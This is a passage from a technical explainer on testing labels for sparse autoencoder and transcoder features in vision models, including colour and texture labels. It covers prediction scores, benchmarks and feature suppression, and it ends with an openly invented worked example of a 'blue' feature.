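The test needs images that were not used to choose the label. The researcher draws patches from them, hides the activations, and asks a person or a model to predict from the label how strongly the feature fires on each patch. Ding and colleagues' annotators had an easier task, because they judged words against icons without predicting activations.

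The sample should include patches on which the feature fires weakly, since a label written from the strongest examples is often too narrow. It should also include near misses, such as purple, turquoise or overcast-grey patches for "blue", and checks, ripples or single edges for "striped". Images made for a tuning curve can supply more near misses. If the sample contains only strong examples and random patches, "blue", "sky" and "smooth" may all pass, because each separates clear sky from gravel. An insertion test like that of Han and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it identifies which patch caused an activation but not which property of the patch caused it.

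A sample with equal numbers of active and inactive patches makes broad labels look better than they are. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of all patches, and 95% of those are blue, but 10% of the inactive patches are also blue. In a balanced sample, the label "blue" correctly predicts whether the feature fires 92.5% of the time. In the full collection, 10.85% of patches are blue and 0.95% are both blue and active, so the feature is inactive on more than 90% of blue patches. A narrower label, such as "deep blue", might fit better.

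To correct for this, the researcher can weight each patch by how common its group is in the full collection, then calculate the Pearson correlation or the F1 score. F1 combines the share of active patches that fit the label with the share of fitting patches that are active. Pearson correlation and F1 are among the five scores that passed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

### The vision autointerpretability score

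Language models can do the predicting, which makes it possible to test many features. Researchers first used this approach on text, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts it to SAEs on vision models:

1. Train an SAE on a vision encoder's patch vectors.
2. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe each of the 16 squares. The prompt asks for texture, shapes and colours.
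3. For one feature, find the ten images with the highest average activation. Show a language model the captions for five of them, along with the feature's activation on each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask which concept makes the feature fire.
4. Give a language model that concept and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation on each of the 160 squares.
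5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The result is the feature's autointerpretability score. The researchers averaged this score over about 200 features for each of 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder (DINOv2, SigLIP or an image classifier) and image collection.

| Type of SAE | Features active per patch | Mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time | About 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 |
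| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | About 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | About 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The low TopK scores shouldn't count against the transcoders in Gemma 3, because these TopK SAEs let about 2,460 of 12,288 features fire on each patch, whereas the transcoders of Damianos and colleagues allow 64 of 40,960.

The captions seem to carry information about the features. With one SAE, shuffling the captions between squares lowered the mean score from 0.35 to −0.01. A larger language model didn't necessarily help, since versions of Gemma 4 with 4 billion and 26 billion parameters both scored 0.33. The captions may therefore limit the score more than the language model does.

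The evidence that the score matches human judgement comes from a small study with 16 usable participants and two features, "branches" and "water", neither of which is a colour. The participants saw five images with the activations marked, described the concept, and then rated every square of ten new images as low, medium or high. Their scores averaged 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the participants' and model's scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from weak to strong.

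### What captions do to colour and texture

Asking the captioner for texture, shapes and colours should make it less likely to name only objects. But the captions often list several properties of a square without giving their locations. One caption describes a bird's wing as a mix of grey, brown and white, which doesn't help much if the feature responds to only one of those colours. Captions also often omit the exact hue or the angle of a stripe. Most of the common words in the resulting explanations were generic.

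One of the paper's examples shows how a doubtful colour label can score well. The language model labelled a DINOv2 feature as responding to green vegetation, and this label scored 0.76. But among the squares used to produce the label, one of blue and white sky had an activation of 6, the same as a green leaf and higher than a patch of green grass. Two squares of feathers had an activation of 3. "Outdoor background" would fit these squares at least as well. The images were all photographs of birds, so a label can predict which squares show background and still be wrong about the colour.

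The choice of images also disadvantages low-level features. The method averages activations over squares and whole images, which penalises features that fire on small regions. A feature must also be active on more than 320 squares to qualify, which may exclude rare colours. The prediction test uses five strongly activating images and five random ones, with no deliberate near misses.

A low score is therefore weak evidence against a colour or texture label. The feature may be unclear, but the caption may also have left out the relevant detail, or the language model may have made a mistake. The paper suggests that newer vision-language models could look at the images directly. Selecting images by their most active patch and adding near misses would also help for low-level features.

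The scores show no clear trend across layers. For a ReLU SAE on DINOv2 and the bird photographs, the mean score was 0.30 at layer 2, 0.40 at layer 5, 0.30 at layer 8 and 0.35 at the final layer. At layer 2, the encoder's own dimensions scored almost the same as the SAE features, although only about 19 of the 200 dimensions had a usable score.

### Why interpretability scores disagree

The same paper compared the autointerpretability score with six common measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the monosemanticity score (how similar a feature's activating images are). Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and only one of these had the expected sign. All three pairs involved sparsity or the geometry of the dictionary. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other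 measure.

The SAE with the highest mean monosemanticity score (0.106) had an autointerpretability score of only 0.16. The one with the highest autointerpretability score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the formula the paper uses for monosemanticity:

MS = Σ a_i a_l s_il / (n(n − 1))

Here a_i is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, s_il is the similarity of images i and l according to another vision model, and the sum runs over all pairs of different images. The formula divides by the number of all pairs, including those where the feature is inactive, so sparse features get low scores however clear they are. A feature that fires at full strength on 1% of the images and is inactive on the rest can score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. The formula also compares whole images, which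 further lowers the score of a feature that responds to yellow on both lemons and taxis.

The correlations show that a good result on one measure can't replace a test of the label. Because they compare averages for whole SAEs, they don't show whether the measures agree about individual features.

Some measures can't be used to identify colour features. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared SAE features with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that places ImageNet's object classes in broader categories. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing every class on which the feature fires, then calculated the share of that category's classes on which it fires. This works for a feature for whales, but a feature for yellow might fire on 20 classes, from lemons to school buses, whose smallest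 shared category contains nearly all 1,000 classes. The yellow feature would then score about 0.02, even if it responded perfectly to yellow.

### A benchmark with colours and patterns

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a ready-made test of colour and pattern labels. Its benchmark uses bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, including the colour and pattern of individual body parts, such as brown upperparts or a striped breast. A second set of photographs has labels only for objects.

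For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues look for a small group of SAE features that fire on the right images. They start with the feature that best matches the attribute, set aside the positive images it accounts for, and add the feature that best matches the rest. They stop when the F1 score no longer improves, or at three features. The group counts as active if any of its features is active. Groups did better than single features, which would make sense if a dictionary has one feature for yellow and others for the body part. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

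They then test the matches on near misses. Using an image generator, they edited bird photographs to change a single attribute, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs of original and edited images. Their score for a set of pairs is

T = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in whether the group for the attribute the edit added fires, and Δ_rem is the same average for the attribute the edit removed. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of the pairs and the "plain" group switches off in 50%, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 1.1 out of a possible 2.

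Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on this test, whereas the monosemanticity score barely distinguished them from trained SAEs. For TopK SAEs on CLIP, matches with annotated bird attributes improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A feature can evidently match an attribute's annotations across ordinary photographs without responding properly when only that attribute changes.

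The examples show how colour labels can go wrong. For brown upperparts, the four images that most activated the matching features were all correct. For orange upperparts, three of the four had no such annotation because the orange was on the bird's underside, so "orange" would have been a better label. None of the top images for purple underparts showed any, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to their rarity in the collection. For striped breasts, the images looked right but some of the annotations were wrong.

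Klotz and colleagues average their main scores over all attributes, so it isn't clear whether colours and patterns score higher or lower than shapes. They also trained the SAEs on the final layer's class token, which represents the whole image, so the benchmark doesn't test patch-level features in early layers.

The edits are also imperfect. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected 10.7% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Groups matched to attributes the edit should not have changed switched on or off about 21% of the time. Klotz and colleagues consider this rate low, but it is high enough that a single edited pair is only weak evidence about a label.

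The edited pairs could be useful for transcoders in a vision encoder. A researcher could pick a patch where a feature fires and compare the feature's activation before and after the patch's colour changes.

### Suppressing a feature

Another way to test a label is to reduce the feature's activation inside the model and see whether the answer changes as the label predicts. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with an SAE on a late layer of CLIP:

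1. Encode each patch vector with the SAE and reconstruct it.
2. Record the reconstruction error.
3. Change the activation of the chosen feature.
4. Reconstruct the vector from the changed activations.
5. Add the recorded error back.
6. Run the rest of the model and compare the new answer with the original one.

Adding back the error means that the change affects only the chosen feature. If its activation goes from z to v and its decoder vector is d, the six steps amount to replacing the patch vector x with

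x′ = x + (v − z)d

Setting v to zero removes the feature's contribution. Setting v to a negative value adds the opposite of d, so it doesn't test what happens without the feature.

Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify 200 bird species from CLIP's output, with an accuracy of 79.9%. In a picture of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a feature whose top examples showed blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They give three more examples:

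| Suppressed feature | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow, which has no red |
| Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |

In each case, the new species lacks the property in the label, as one would expect if the labels were right. But these are chosen examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often suppression gave the expected result or what happened when they suppressed other features.

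The blue jay result could also occur if the feature represents a jay's wing rather than blue. Suppressing it would still weaken the evidence for "blue jay", and the classifier would move to its second choice. If that was already Clark's nutcracker, suppressing almost any feature that supports "blue jay" could produce the same switch. A better test would suppress the feature in pictures of many blue birds, record the scores for all 200 species, and compare the result with the effect of suppressing other features that contribute equally to "blue jay". If the label is right, the scores of other blue species, such as the indigo bunting, should fall too.

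### Why a transcoder feature needs two tests

Yang and colleagues change transcoder features in Gemma 3 with the same formula, adding (v − z)d to the token's residual stream vector. The encoder vector helps determine z, but the direction of the change depends only on the decoder vector d. Suppressing a feature therefore tests what it writes, not what makes it fire, which can be tested by predicting its activation on new patches.

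The two tests may support different labels for a transcoder feature. If a feature fires on blue patches but writes a direction that makes "sky" more likely, suppressing it would make the model less likely to mention the sky, but might not change its answer about the colour of a car.

Suppressing a feature labelled "blue" may change the model's answer from "blue" to "grey" even if the label is wrong. The feature may carry information about an object that is usually blue, or suppressing it may simply disrupt the model. Damianos and colleagues' patch-removal experiments suggest asking control questions that don't depend on the image, and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions as well as the probability of the expected word. If suppressing the feature also changes the answers to arithmetic questions, or makes the model less certain in general, the effect isn't specific to colour. Suppressing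 random features by an equal amount gives a further comparison.

A label may still be right if suppressing its feature has no effect. Suppression removes only what that feature adds at one layer. The residual stream may still carry colour information from the vision encoder, and near-duplicate features in other layers may compensate.

Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a version of Gemma 3 with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the changes by inspection. Errors in the transcoders could alter the result, so a researcher testing a label should repeat the intervention in the original model by subtracting zd from the MLP's output.

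A more specific test changes the input and checks the effect of the feature on the output. The researcher changes a blue car to red, runs the model on the red version, and restores only this feature's activation to its value for the blue car. If the model's answer moves back towards "blue", the feature carries colour information that the model uses. A feature for cars should fire about equally on both versions, so restoring its activation would change little.

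### A worked check of a "blue" feature

Suppose a feature in an early layer of Gemma 3's decoder has the proposed label "blue". All the numbers in this example are invented.

Of the 20 patches that activate the feature most, 19 are blue. The researcher begins with an easy test, using 20 strongly activating patches from new photographs and 20 random patches. Again, 19 of the strongly activating patches are blue. None of the random patches is blue, but the feature fires on one of them. The label therefore correctly predicts whether the feature fires for 38 of the 40 patches, or 95%.

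Nearly all of the blue patches show clear sky, however, which is smooth as well as blue. To separate the two properties, the researcher collects 400 held-out patches without looking at their activations:

| Held-out patches | Number | "Blue" predicts | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and smooth, such as clear sky | 100 | Active | 91 |
| Blue and textured, such as denim | 100 | Active | 14 |
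| Another colour and smooth, such as a white wall | 100 | Inactive | 83 |
| Another colour and textured, such as gravel | 100 | Inactive | 4 |

The label "blue" is right for only 218 of the 400 patches (54.5%), and its correlation with whether the feature fires is 0.09. "Smooth" is right for 356 patches (89%), with a correlation of 0.78. When the feature fires on smooth patches of other colours, it usually activates only weakly, so these patches rarely appeared among the top examples.

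The researcher thought of "smooth" before seeing these results but chose it because of them, so the label needs a test on new patches. It is right for 174 of 200 new patches (87%). Plain squares in 36 hues of equal luminance all produce similar activations, which is further evidence against "blue".

For the output test, the researcher sets the feature to zero in 100 outdoor photographs. When the model is asked the colour of a blue object, the average probability of "blue" goes from 0.71 to 0.70. When it is asked what lies behind a building, the probability of "sky" falls from 0.64 to 0.41. Suppressing random features by the same amount changes either probability by no more than 0.02. The researcher therefore replaces the label "blue" with two descriptions: the feature fires on smooth areas, and it makes the answer "sky" more likely.
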